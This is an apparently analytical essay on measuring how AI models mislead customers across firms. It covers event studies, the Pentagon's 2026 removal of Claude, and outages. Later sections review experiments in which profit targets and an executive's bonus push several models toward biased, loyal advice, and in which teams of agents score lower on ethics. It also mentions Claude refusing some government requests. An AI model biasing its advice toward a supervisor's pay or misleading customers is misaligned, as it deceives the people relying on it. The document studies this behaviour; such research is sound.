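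Which model a firm adopts also depends on when it first buys one. In early December 2025, OpenAI was getting 60% of the money that first-time buyers spent on OpenAI and Anthropic products. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that by mid-March, Anthropic was getting over 73% of that spending. The date alone has no obvious effect on how a firm treats its customers. Late adopters may differ from early ones in other ways, but firm effects absorb those differences if they last.

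Some firms may choose a model for its supplier's reputation. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* says Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, although OpenAI's rival coding product was cheaper and roughly as good. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic had become fashionable, partly because of a backlash over OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department. If this conjecture is right, firms that care about a supplier's principles may also be more careful about what their agents tell customers. A lasting concern of this kind would not bias the comparison, but a scandal would if it led a firm to change its supplier and rewrite its agent's instructions in the same month.

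Price has a clearer effect on which model firms use. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. A firm that is short of money may choose a cheaper model and also push its agent harder to keep customers, which would make the cheaper model look less honest. Firm effects would not correct this error if the shortage began when the firm switched models.

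Price changes also make spending a poor measure of which model did the work. Ramp found that Anthropic's share of token spending rose by 9.2 percentage points between late September and late October 2026, but its share of tokens rose by only 3.7, because OpenAI's average price had fallen much further than Anthropic's. These figures come from customers who use Ramp's tool for managing token costs, and Ramp says they are not representative of its total AI spending.

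In regulated industries, the reason for choosing a model often affects conduct directly. MIT Sloan quotes researcher Frank Nagle as saying that companies may find it easier to settle regulatory and security concerns with closed models than with open ones. A bank that chooses a closed model for this reason probably also has compliance staff checking what its agent says. A simple comparison of closed and open models would then partly compare supervised firms with unsupervised ones.

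Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of the firms on Ramp that paid for AI in June 2026 used a platform that serves open models. These firms' median spending per employee was about 23 times that of the median AI-buying firm, and 96.4% of them also used OpenAI or Anthropic. This overlap should link open models to the others in the data, but mainly through very heavy users of AI, so the estimated differences may not apply to other firms.

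### Models that come with the cloud contract

Many large firms get their models through a contract with a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. SaaStr, a trade publication, points out that firms often don't make these purchases on a corporate card, so Ramp's data miss them. Ramp puts Google at 4.5% of businesses in April 2026, but says this is probably an undercount because many firms get Google's models as part of its office software. By contrast, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* gives Google 21% of large firms' spending on language models in 2025. Although the two figures measure different things, the gap between them is large enough to matter.

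Annual reports give a similar impression. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted the AI suppliers that companies named in their 2025 reports and found Microsoft in 98, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Only 19.2% of reports named any supplier. Even when a company names Microsoft, a researcher cannot tell which model it uses, because Microsoft sells other developers' models.

Researchers can probably learn the most from firms that chose a model because of an existing cloud contract, since a firm that signed with Microsoft years ago to store its data was not thinking about what an AI agent would tell customers who want to cancel.

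### How many firms provide a comparison?

A firm that keeps one model throughout contributes nothing to the comparison of models, though it can help estimate seasonal changes or the effect of a new bonus.

Many firms pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may not use both for the same work. In May 2026, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* reported that 52% of firms using either company used both. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* suggests that engineers often prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If the teams also have different targets, comparing the models within the firm is like comparing two firms that each use one model.

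Fewer firms seem to switch suppliers entirely. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a survey in which 11% of teams at large firms had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. A study of model changes at such firms would therefore compare successive models from one developer far more often than models from rival developers. Smaller firms may change suppliers more often. Ramp found that about 4% of its customers cancelled with OpenAI each month, and about the same share cancelled with Anthropic. At a constant rate, about 39% would cancel within a year, though cancelling does not always mean moving to a new supplier.

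### Which tasks go to which model

Selection also happens inside a firm, because firms often send harder or riskier work to the stronger model. Suppose models X and Y each mislead in 10% of difficult cancellations and 2% of easy ones. If 70% of X's cases are difficult but only 20% of Y's are, X's overall rate is 7.6% and Y's is 3.6%. This 4-point gap comes entirely from how the firm allocates cases, and a constant for each firm and month does not remove it.

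The allocation can also change over time. Suppose X handles 40 difficult and 60 easy cases a day, and misleads in 5.2% of them on average. To save money, the firm moves 30 of the easy cases to a cheaper model. X's rate rises to 6.6%, although it behaves the same way as before in each kind of case. Firms seem to be moving work this way. Fortune (2026), using Ramp's data, reported that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

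Different departments also use AI for different work. Kharazian found that in October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. He expects customer service to rely on cheaper and faster models. If it does, the differences between expensive and cheap models across whole firms will partly reflect the differences between software engineering and customer service work.

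Some firms use a router, a program that assigns each request to a model. This makes allocation more selective, but it can also help the researcher. If a router scores each request for difficulty and sends everything above 60 to model X, requests that score 59 and 61 should be almost equally difficult. Comparing the models on requests just above and just below the cut-off removes most of the bias. The result applies only to requests of about that difficulty, and the researcher can make the comparison only if the firm keeps the scores.

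### Remedies and their limits

If firms run X and Y side by side, including a separate constant for each firm in each month removes the false 2-point effect in the earlier example. Where teams have their own targets, the researcher needs a constant for each team in each month instead. But this drops every firm that replaces one model completely with another, and those are the firms where badly timed switches cause the problem.

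Comparing the models within one type of task is only as reliable as the records' descriptions of the cases. If staff send angry customers to X and nobody records the anger, "cancellation" is too broad a category for a fair comparison. The firm could avoid this problem by picking 5% of requests at random and randomly assigning each to one of the two models.

The researcher can also restrict the comparison to firms bound by contract to the same cloud provider. These firms can use the same models, usually from the same host, but they still choose among them. A better comparison is possible when a provider adds a model. Suppose cloud A starts selling Y in June and cloud B does not. The researcher compares all of A's customers with all of B's, including those that ignore Y, so the result does not depend on which firms chose to try it. If A's customers move 40% of their contacts from X to Y, and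 their misleading rate falls by 1.2 points relative to B's, the implied gap between the models is 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 points.

That calculation assumes that nothing else changed at cloud A in June and that contracts limit which models firms use. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* says, based on conversations with buyers, that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive. If firms on cloud B can easily buy Y elsewhere, the difference between the two groups will be small and hard to measure.

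Some bias will probably remain, but the researcher can put bounds on it. For badly timed switches:

false effect = share of switches that coincide with another change × effect of that change

Suppose the study finds that X misleads in 3 more contacts per hundred than Y. Firms' records suggest that at most half the switches to X coincided with tighter targets. Other firms tightened their targets without changing models, and their rates rose by at most 4 points. Tighter targets would then account for at most 2 points of the gap, so the true gap is between 1 and 3 points before allowing for sampling error. Tighter targets could explain the whole gap only if they coincided with at least three-quarters of the switches.

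The bounds are reliable only if both limits are correct. Firms that tighten targets when they switch models may tighten them more than other firms do, which would make the true gap smaller than 1 point. If some firms relaxed their targets when they adopted X, the true gap could be larger than 3 points.

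## What can be learned when a firm changes its model?

The bounds on badly timed switches depend on estimates of what else firms changed. A researcher can test some of those estimates with an event study, which compares conduct month by month before and after a switch. If misleading statements become less frequent in the month when firms replace model X with model Y, the new model is a plausible cause, but not if the decline began three months earlier.

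### How to build an event study

Suppose 20 firms replace X with Y in various months and 30 similar firms keep X throughout. The researcher takes four steps:

1. Number each firm's months from its own switch. Month 0 is the month of the switch, and month −1 is the last full month with X.
2. Subtract each firm's rate in month −1 from its rate in every other month. This removes lasting differences between firms.
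3. Calculate the change over the same calendar months at the firms that kept X, and subtract it. This removes changes that affected everyone.
4. Average the results for each numbered month and plot them with their confidence intervals.

These invented averages show the calculation:

| Month | Misleading rate, switching firms | Misleading rate, firms that kept X | Difference in change since month −1 |
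|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12.1% | 10.0% | +0.1 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 9.9% | 0.0 |
| −1 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 0 (starting point) |
| 0 | 9.6% | 9.8% | −2.2 |
| 1 | 8.5% | 9.5% | −3.0 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% | −3.0 |

Between month −1 and month 2, the rate fell by 3.6 points at the firms that switched and by 0.6 points at the firms that kept X, which leaves 3 points attributable to the switch. The drop in month 0 is smaller because most firms switched partway through the month.

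A regression can do all four steps at once:

y_jt = φ_j + τ_t + Σ θ_k D_jkt + ε_jt

Here φ_j is firm j's constant and τ_t is calendar month t's constant. D_jkt equals 1 if firm j is k months from its switch in month t, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every k except −1, and each θ_k is one point on the plot. Firms that kept X have a D of 0 in every month, so they help only to estimate the calendar-month constants.

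The two groups can have different rates, such as 12% and 10%. But the method assumes that if the switching firms had kept X, their rate would have changed by the same amount as the other firms' rate. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the switch, so they check whether the two groups' rates were already moving differently in the months before it.

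### Two checks from research on wages

Card, Heining and Kline (2013) developed the best-known version of these checks for German wages. Bonhomme and colleagues explain that the 2013 paper needed them because its model used the records of 16 million workers to predict what each would earn at any of 1.5 million workplaces, when each had worked at very few of them.

The researcher first checks whether the outcome moved before the switch. In the German records, for example, pay did not dip beforehand. For AI models, the most likely problem is that a firm switches after a bad month. Suppose its misleading rate is normally 10%, a confusing price change pushes it to 14%, and managers blame model X and replace it. The next month, customers understand the new prices and the rate returns to 10%. Measured from month −1, the month before the switch, the new model seems to have cut the rate by 4 points.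 The researcher can spot the error by seeing on the plot that the rate jumped just before the switch, and can then measure the change from an earlier, more typical period instead.

A flat line before the switch is reassuring only if the estimates are precise. If each monthly estimate has a margin of error of 2 points, a researcher could easily miss a drift of half a point a month. Over three months, that drift would add up to 1.5 points, half of a 3-point effect. Even a flat line wouldn't show whether managers rewrote the instructions on the day they installed the new model.

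The second check compares moves in opposite directions. Card, Heining and Kline sorted workplaces into four groups by how much a mover's colleagues earned. Workers who went from the lowest-paying group to the highest gained about as much as workers who went the other way lost. A model with additive worker and firm effects predicts this symmetry. If people had moved mainly to employers that suited them unusually well, workers moving in either direction would have tended to gain.

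The same comparison can correct for side effects of switching. Suppose X misleads in m more contacts per hundred than Y, and every switch also changes the rate by s points, because managers review the agent's instructions whenever they install a new model. Then:

change from X to Y = −m + s

change from Y to X = m + s

m is half the difference between the two changes, and s is half their sum. If the rate falls by 5 points after switches from X to Y and rises by 1 point after switches from Y to X, then m is 3 and s is −2. A study of only the switches to Y would have estimated the gap between the models at 5 points.

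This correction works only if s is the same in both directions. It would differ if firms left X because of a scandal and left Y because of its price. A negative s can also mean that each firm moved to the model that misled less in its own setting, and then no single gap describes both groups.

### When firms switch at different times

Many researchers use a simpler regression, with a constant for each firm, a constant for each month and one coefficient for having switched. This can fail badly when firms switch at different times and the effect grows. Suppose replacing X with Y cuts the misleading rate by 1 point in the first month and by 3 points in the second, as staff learn how to instruct Y:

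| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (switches in month 2) | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Firm B (switches in month 3) | 10% | 10% | 9% |

In month 2, A's rate falls by 1 point while B's stays the same, so the regression correctly estimates that switching lowered the rate by 1 point. In month 3, the regression uses A as the comparison for B, although A has already switched. B's rate falls by 1 point and A's falls by 2, so B's switch seems to have raised its rate by 1 point. The regression averages the two comparisons and gets an effect of zero, although both firms misled fewer customers after switching.

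Newer estimators avoid this error by comparing firms that switch only with firms that have not yet switched or never do. They estimate the effect separately for each group of firms that switched in the same month, then average the results. If firm C keeps X and its rate stays at 10%, the researcher gets the right answers, −1 and −3 for firm A and −1 for firm B.

Without firms like C, the newer estimators can recover the effect only for A's first month. They also discard comparisons that the simple regression uses, so their results are less precise. With more than two models, the researcher should treat switches from X to Y and from X to Z as different events, and compare the firms that make each switch with firms that still use X. If the comparison firms used another model that its developer updated in the meantime, the update would distort the result.

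### Claude's removal from the US government

These checks can't rule out other changes that managers made on the day of the switch. Such changes are less likely when the switch is forced on the firm from outside, which is why economists studied chief executives' deaths. The reason for the switch should also be unrelated to how the firm's agent had been behaving. Some similar users should keep the old model for comparison, and the affected firm's targets, instructions and permissions should stay the same.

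The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 meets some of these conditions. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and wanted to be free to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, summarises a second case that Anthropic brought in Washington.

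| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk. |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders its removal from all the department's systems within 180 days. |
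| 26 March | The California court suspends the February orders and the designation before it, but leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a separate exclusion. |
| 27 August | The California court rules against the government on most claims. |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the separate exclusion by two votes to one. |
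| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The two rulings are compatible because Hegseth used two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but the February orders to civilian agencies remain blocked.

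In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said after the September ruling that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

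### Why the Pentagon makes a poor test

The Pentagon changed its rules along with its model. It had used Claude under a contract that barred the two disputed uses. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Claude's replacements would have broader permissions. Suppose agents declined 6% of requests with Claude and 1% with its replacement. The 5-point fall could be due to the model, the permissions or both. To separate them, a researcher would need records of Claude working under the new terms, but Anthropic never accepted those terms.

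A researcher could reduce this problem by studying only tasks that both sets of terms allowed, such as summarising reports. According to the California ruling, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits, so the limits should not have affected Claude's answers on such tasks.

The comparison would still be between unusual versions of the models. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security users. Unlike the commercial version's safeguards, its monitoring could not block an answer. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the models replacing Claude at the Pentagon were also tuned for military use. Any estimated gap might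 not apply to the versions that most firms buy.

Refusals are a particularly risky outcome to study here, because they may have contributed to the decision to remove Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the appeals court's finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court, by contrast, found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising the government in public, and that outside the contract talks its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Neither court's account of the decision depends on Claude having given false answers, so a researcher could study false statements with less worry that they had caused the switch.

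The Pentagon also offers few good comparisons. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that in March no company other than Anthropic had models running on the Pentagon's classified systems. An office that did classified work therefore can't be compared with a similar one that used a different model throughout. The memo allowed exemptions only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, so the offices that kept Claude longest probably had the most unusual tasks. Tasks may also have changed from month to month, because the military was using Claude in the war with Iran.

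Even the date of the switch is unclear. The 180 days in the March memo ended on 1 September, but Mondaq gives the deadline as 30 September. The researcher would need usage logs to see when each office changed models. A single model name would be less likely to refer to several models in these logs than in commercial records, because a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems stayed fixed until the department had tested and approved a new one.

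### Civilian agencies and contractors

Civilian agencies provide a better test because they lost Claude over a dispute they were not part of. Many acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. The January memo about "any lawful use" covered only the Pentagon's contracts, so the civilian agencies' permissions could have stayed the same, unless their contracts for replacement models contained new terms.

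A fast switch can leave an office without a replacement model. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to identify possible alternatives to Claude. At an office with no substitute ready, an event study would at first compare Claude with no AI at all. The researcher should include only offices that moved the same work to another model, and compare them with offices that already had it. Results from the comparison offices would show whether the agency's workload or rules changed at the same time.

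The forced period also lasted only 27 days, from the President's order to the California court's injunction, which let agencies use Claude again but did not require them to. Agencies that went back to Claude chose to, so their return is weaker evidence than their departure. Returning did become easier. According to an earlier notice on Mondaq, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, had ended a deal through which many of them got Claude. By September the deal was available again at $1 per user, and Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that it was extended to the end of October. Some agencies may instead have taken up a different Anthropic model. The California ruling cites news reports that NASA, which had dropped at least some of its access to Anthropic's services, began deploying Claude Mythos in the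 spring.

Defence contractors may provide the best comparison. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld applies contract by contract, so a company might have to stop using Claude on Pentagon work but could keep using it for commercial customers. Researchers could then compare the two teams within the same company and month. If the misleading rate falls by 2.5 points on Pentagon work and by 0.5 points on commercial work, nothing that affected both teams equally can explain the 2-point difference.

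This comparison would work poorly for March. Hegseth's first order forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside military work, and many began looking for ways to stop relying on the company. Some may have also stopped using Claude in their work for commercial customers. The National Law Review told contractors that no binding exclusion existed yet, so those that left early were being cautious. Cautious companies may also supervise their agents more closely.

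To avoid this selection, the researcher can group work by whether an official later ordered Claude's removal, regardless of when the company stopped using it. The researcher can then divide the difference between the groups' misleading rates by the share of work that moved, as with the cloud provider that added a model. The result would be wrong if the contractor also tightened its supervision of Pentagon work.

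The thousands of affected employees all lost Claude because of one dispute, so their switches were not independent. Anything else that happened to government work in the same weeks would also affect many of them at once. Standard errors that treat each conversation as a separate experiment would therefore be far too small.

### Retirements, cut-offs, suspensions and outages

Suppliers' decisions can force ordinary firms to change models. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5 to be retired from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. In August it said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the date. Firms can also lose a new model when it is suspended, as Claude Fable 5 was after its June launch, or lose any model for a few hours in an outage.

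| Event | Who loses the model | Possible comparison | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's retirement | People who use it in ChatGPT or Codex | Firms already using its replacement | Features of the two products |
| Cursor's loss of access | Cursor's customers who use OpenAI's models | Cursor's customers who already use other models | Cursor's prices, defaults and instructions under its new owner |
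| Fable 5's suspension | Firms that adopted it soon after launch | Firms still using an earlier Claude model | Safeguards, if the developer alters them before restoring access |
| An outage | Every firm that depends on the failed service | Firms using other services in the same hours | Delays, and more cases passed to human staff |

Developers rarely retire a model because of how one client's agent behaved. But they usually announce the retirement in advance, so firms that dislike the replacement can leave early. Researchers should therefore sample every firm that was using the old model before the announcement, whatever it switched to afterwards. Firms also tend to move to a newer model from the same developer, so researchers can learn little from a retirement about how rival developers' models compare. If other customers can still use the old model directly through the developer's programming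 interface, they provide a second comparison group.

Cursor's case is harder to interpret because the company changed owners as well as model suppliers. Its new owner has its own AI models and a reason to steer customers towards them. Customers would have to stop using OpenAI's models but could choose which model to use next, and those who wanted a cautious coding agent might choose differently from those who wanted a fast one. A researcher could reasonably estimate the average effect of losing OpenAI's models across all customers, but would have to be much more careful about attributing the change to any one replacement.

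The main difficulty with a suspension is that early adopters are unusual. They may have less settled instructions and more staff watching a new agent closely. If the model returns unchanged, the firm will have switched from the old model to the new one, back to the old one, and then to the new one again. A real difference between the models should appear with the new model, disappear when it is suspended, and reappear when it returns. If the developer changes the safeguards before the model returns, the firm will be using a different product in the second period.

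Outages come closest to keeping incentives fixed. If model X fails and the firm's software automatically sends customers to Y, managers have no time to change bonuses or targets. The firm switches back when X recovers, so the researcher can check within a day whether any change in outcomes reverses. However, the comparison shows how Y behaves as an emergency substitute, working under instructions the firm wrote for X and serving customers who may be angry about the wait. Customers who can wait may also return later, so Y may serve a different mix of customers than X does.

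Outages also produce little data. A firm with 100,000 contacts a month has about 137 an hour, so a three-hour outage gives it about 411 contacts with Y. If Y misleads in 9% of them, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and a 3-point gap from X would be barely distinguishable from chance. Ten similar outages would reduce the standard error to about 0.45 points. Pooling 100 firms hit by the same outage would add contacts but not remove the effect of anything else that went wrong at the same time.

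No published study appears to have used an outage or a government ban to compare how different models treat a firm's customers. A firm with a backup model could run a cleaner experiment by sending all its customer contacts to the backup during randomly chosen hours. This would not make customers wait or give human staff extra cases, and the firm could repeat the test until the estimate was precise enough.

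## Does a model differ from its rivals by the same amount under every incentive?

Often it does not. In laboratory experiments, the gap between two models can depend heavily on the incentive they are tested under. The average gap is still useful for some purposes, but it can mislead a firm choosing between models.

### What an interaction does to the estimate

Suppose models X and Y mislead customers at these rates:

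| | Firm A (rewards retention) | Firm B (no such reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12% | 4% |
| Model Y | 4% | 3% |
| Gap between models | 8 points | 1 point |

The gap between the model and its rivals is 8 points at one firm and 1 point at the other, so no single model effect holds at both. If the regression weights the firms equally, it estimates a gap of 4.5 points, which is 3.5 points too low at the first firm and 3.5 points too high at the second.

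To measure how large the interaction is, a researcher can divide each rate into parts:

rate = overall average + model's part + firm's part + combination's part

Model X averages 8% across the two firms, which is 2.25 points above the overall average of 5.75%. Firm A also averages 8%, so its difference is 2.25 points too. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts a rate of 10.25% for X at A. The actual rate is 12%, and the remaining 1.75 points are specific to the combination of X and A. If we square the model, firm and combination parts and add the squares over all four cells, the models account for 38% of the variation, the firms for 38% and the combinations for 23%. The combinations' share would be zero if the model and firm effects were perfectly additive.

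### Points or ratios

The streaming company's original table had equal gaps in percentage points but unequal ratios. The reverse can also happen. Suppose X misleads in 12% of contacts at firm A and 4% at firm B, while Y misleads in 3% and 1%. The gap is 9 points at A and 3 points at B, so there is an interaction when the difference is measured in points. But X misleads four times as often as Y at both firms, so there is no interaction in ratios, and a regression on the logarithm of the rate would fit all four numbers perfectly without an interaction term.

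Percentage points are better for counting harm. If each firm handles 100,000 contacts a month, replacing X with Y would spare 9,000 customers at A and 3,000 at B. Ratios may be better for describing how the two models differ, if the fourfold difference also appears at other firms. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, because afterward they could often pick one that makes an inconvenient interaction disappear.

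In the table above, X misleads three times as often as Y at firm A but only a third more often at firm B, so the gap between the models differs across the firms whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A contrived scale could make the two gaps equal, but it would have to treat the step from 3% to 4% as being as large as the step from 4% to 12%. If X misleads more often than Y at one firm and less often at another, no scale that preserves the order of the rates can make the gaps equal.

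Floors and ceilings also create interactions between model and incentive. If two models almost never mislead anyone at a firm that doesn't reward retention, their rates of misleading people there can't differ by much, even if they would differ widely at a firm that does.

### Profit targets and bonuses

So's experiment on profit targets had eight models act as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. In each trial, a model reviewed one of three documents containing an ambiguous warning, such as a rise in workplace injuries, along with a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert. The instructions came in three versions. One did not mention profit. Another made profitability the primary objective but warned against both needless alarms and missed risks. The third also listed the costs of each kind of error. The experiment ran every combination of model, document and instructions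 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

The second version raised the share of judgments that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 points on average and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Models differed widely, with a shift of 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini, 12 for DeepSeek R1, and close to zero for Qwen, Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Which models responded also depended on the wording. DeepSeek R1 responded only to the second version, while ERNIE and Seed responded mainly to the third, so testing only one version would have produced a different list of susceptible models.

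The paper gives each model's shift but not its starting rate, so we can do only part of the calculation from the first example. The average shift was 6.8 points, which means the five models other than o4-mini, Grok and DeepSeek shifted by at most about 1.3 points on average. The variance of the eight shifts is therefore at least 55, while the square of the average shift is 46, so more than half of the variation that the profit target produced was specific to particular models. Some of that model-specific variation is luck, because each model had only 150 runs per version. A sampling error of about 5 points in each shift could account for nearly half of the variance.

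These results also show a problem with odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event (its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen). The profit target multiplied the odds of a permissive judgment by 1.51 in the simplest calculation and by 2.10 when So added constants for each model and document. The models had not changed, and in a balanced experiment like this one the same constants would leave the difference in rates at 6.8 percentage points. The odds ratio rose because the ratio for a mixed group is not the average of the ratios within it. A study that reports model effects as odds ratios should therefore report the rates as well.

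Even the average effect is uncertain for models outside the experiment, because it included only eight models and they responded so differently. When So allowed for the similarity between runs of the same model, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.10 ran from 0.97 to 4.57, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested a more personal incentive. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to fund a research programme, a marketing campaign or a machine. The documents showed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above the target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the rest, where cutting the research or marketing budget would close the shortfall. So and Imas also varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board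 or an external auditor. All the instructions asked for objective advice.

When models reported to the chief executive, putting the bonus at stake increased the recommended cut by an average of 8.1% of the budget. Five models increased it by 9.5 to 18.8 points, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no increase. The bonus made no detectable difference in a placebo decision about buying equipment that would not affect operating income. By the same partial calculation as before, nearly half of the variation in conduct that the bonus produced was specific to particular models. But So and Imas used pilot tests to choose both more and less responsive models, so this share may not apply to models in general.

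The split between five models and three concerns the bonus and does not show that the five are loyal to whoever supervises them. Even models that reported to the auditor recommended cuts 4.3 points larger when the chief executive's bonus was at stake. The increase was 3.8 points larger for models that reported to the chief executive, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.129, two-sided).

A later experiment with four of the models isolated the effect of the reporting line more directly. All four reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The figures are the increase in the recommended cut when the bonus was at stake.

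| Model | Bonus goes to supervisor | Bonus goes to another executive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Mini | 12.0 points | 4.8 points | 7.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.0 points | 3.5 points | 10.5 points |
| o4-mini | 7.9 points | −0.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen 3 80B | 16.0 points | 10.4 points | 5.6 points |

An additive description fits this table well, since the models account for 41% of the variation, the recipient of the bonus for 56%, and the combination of the two for only 3%. The four differences are closer together than one would expect from their sampling errors, so some of the agreement is probably luck. A model's classification can also be unstable. In the main experiment in April, o4-mini did not respond to its supervisor's bonus, but it did in July, when it was given a document that spelled out who would receive the money.

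### When the payoff crosses a threshold

In the bonus experiments, nobody could say in advance how strongly a model should respond. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which theory predicts the exact point at which a self-interested agent should change its behaviour. An agent could answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or pay to find out which of another agent's options was unsafe. Investigating helped the team, but the agent bore the cost alone and received only a share of the team's reward. In the controlled version of the game, scripted partners ensured that investigating always led to the team's success and that answering its own question never did. The agent's private gain from investigating was:

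gain = share of team reward − 0.35 − cost of investigating

If investigating costs 0.10, the gain is positive only when the agent's share exceeds 45%. Malenfant varied the cost and the share separately, with 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra all changed their behaviour close to the predicted threshold, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Close to the threshold, however, the three differed enormously:

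| Model | Investigates when gain is −0.05 | When gain is 0 | When gain is +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The gap between Opus and Nemotron is about 15 points just below the threshold, 97 points at the threshold and almost zero just above it. A researcher who observed only firms near the threshold would conclude that the two models have very different dispositions, while one who observed firms with stronger incentives would find the models identical. In this table, the incentive accounts for 73% of the variation, the model for 11% and the interaction between them for 16%.

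Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, did not follow the threshold. Both investigated in more than half of the decisions at every cost, and Fable did so in 97.9% of the decisions where it stood to lose. Both identified the better-paying option every time when asked, so a failure to understand the payoffs does not explain their choices.

Malenfant also ran the whole game without scripted partners, and raised the cost of investigating from zero to 0.40. Opus's rate of investigation fell from 100% to 13.3%, while Nemotron's fell from 48.9% to 24.4%. Opus therefore led by 51 percentage points at zero cost and trailed by 11 at 0.40. If this reversal is real, no change of scale can remove it. But each rate comes from only three batches of 15 games, and many of Nemotron's replies did not follow the required format. Muse's rate fell from 76.7% to 3.3% and Fable's from 55.6% to zero.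 Fable's behavior is particularly hard to describe with one constant, because it had investigated almost every time in the scripted version.

### When models work in teams or on other tasks

Firms also differ in how they organise their agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that had separate roles and exchanged messages. The tasks were ten consulting assignments, based on American enforcement cases, and two software projects. One project was to recommend news articles, where misinformation attracted more readers, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

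Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics score, which runs from 0 to 1, measured adherence to Anthropic's published principles in the consulting tasks. In the software projects, it reflected the share of misinformation recommended or sepsis cases missed. Human raters who did not know which system had written a consulting proposal also scored the teams lower, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

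Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the interaction explicitly. Their coefficients imply the following differences between the two models:

| Task | Opus 4.5's lead on ethics as a single agent | Opus 4.5's lead on ethics in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| News recommendations | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.02 | 0.17 |

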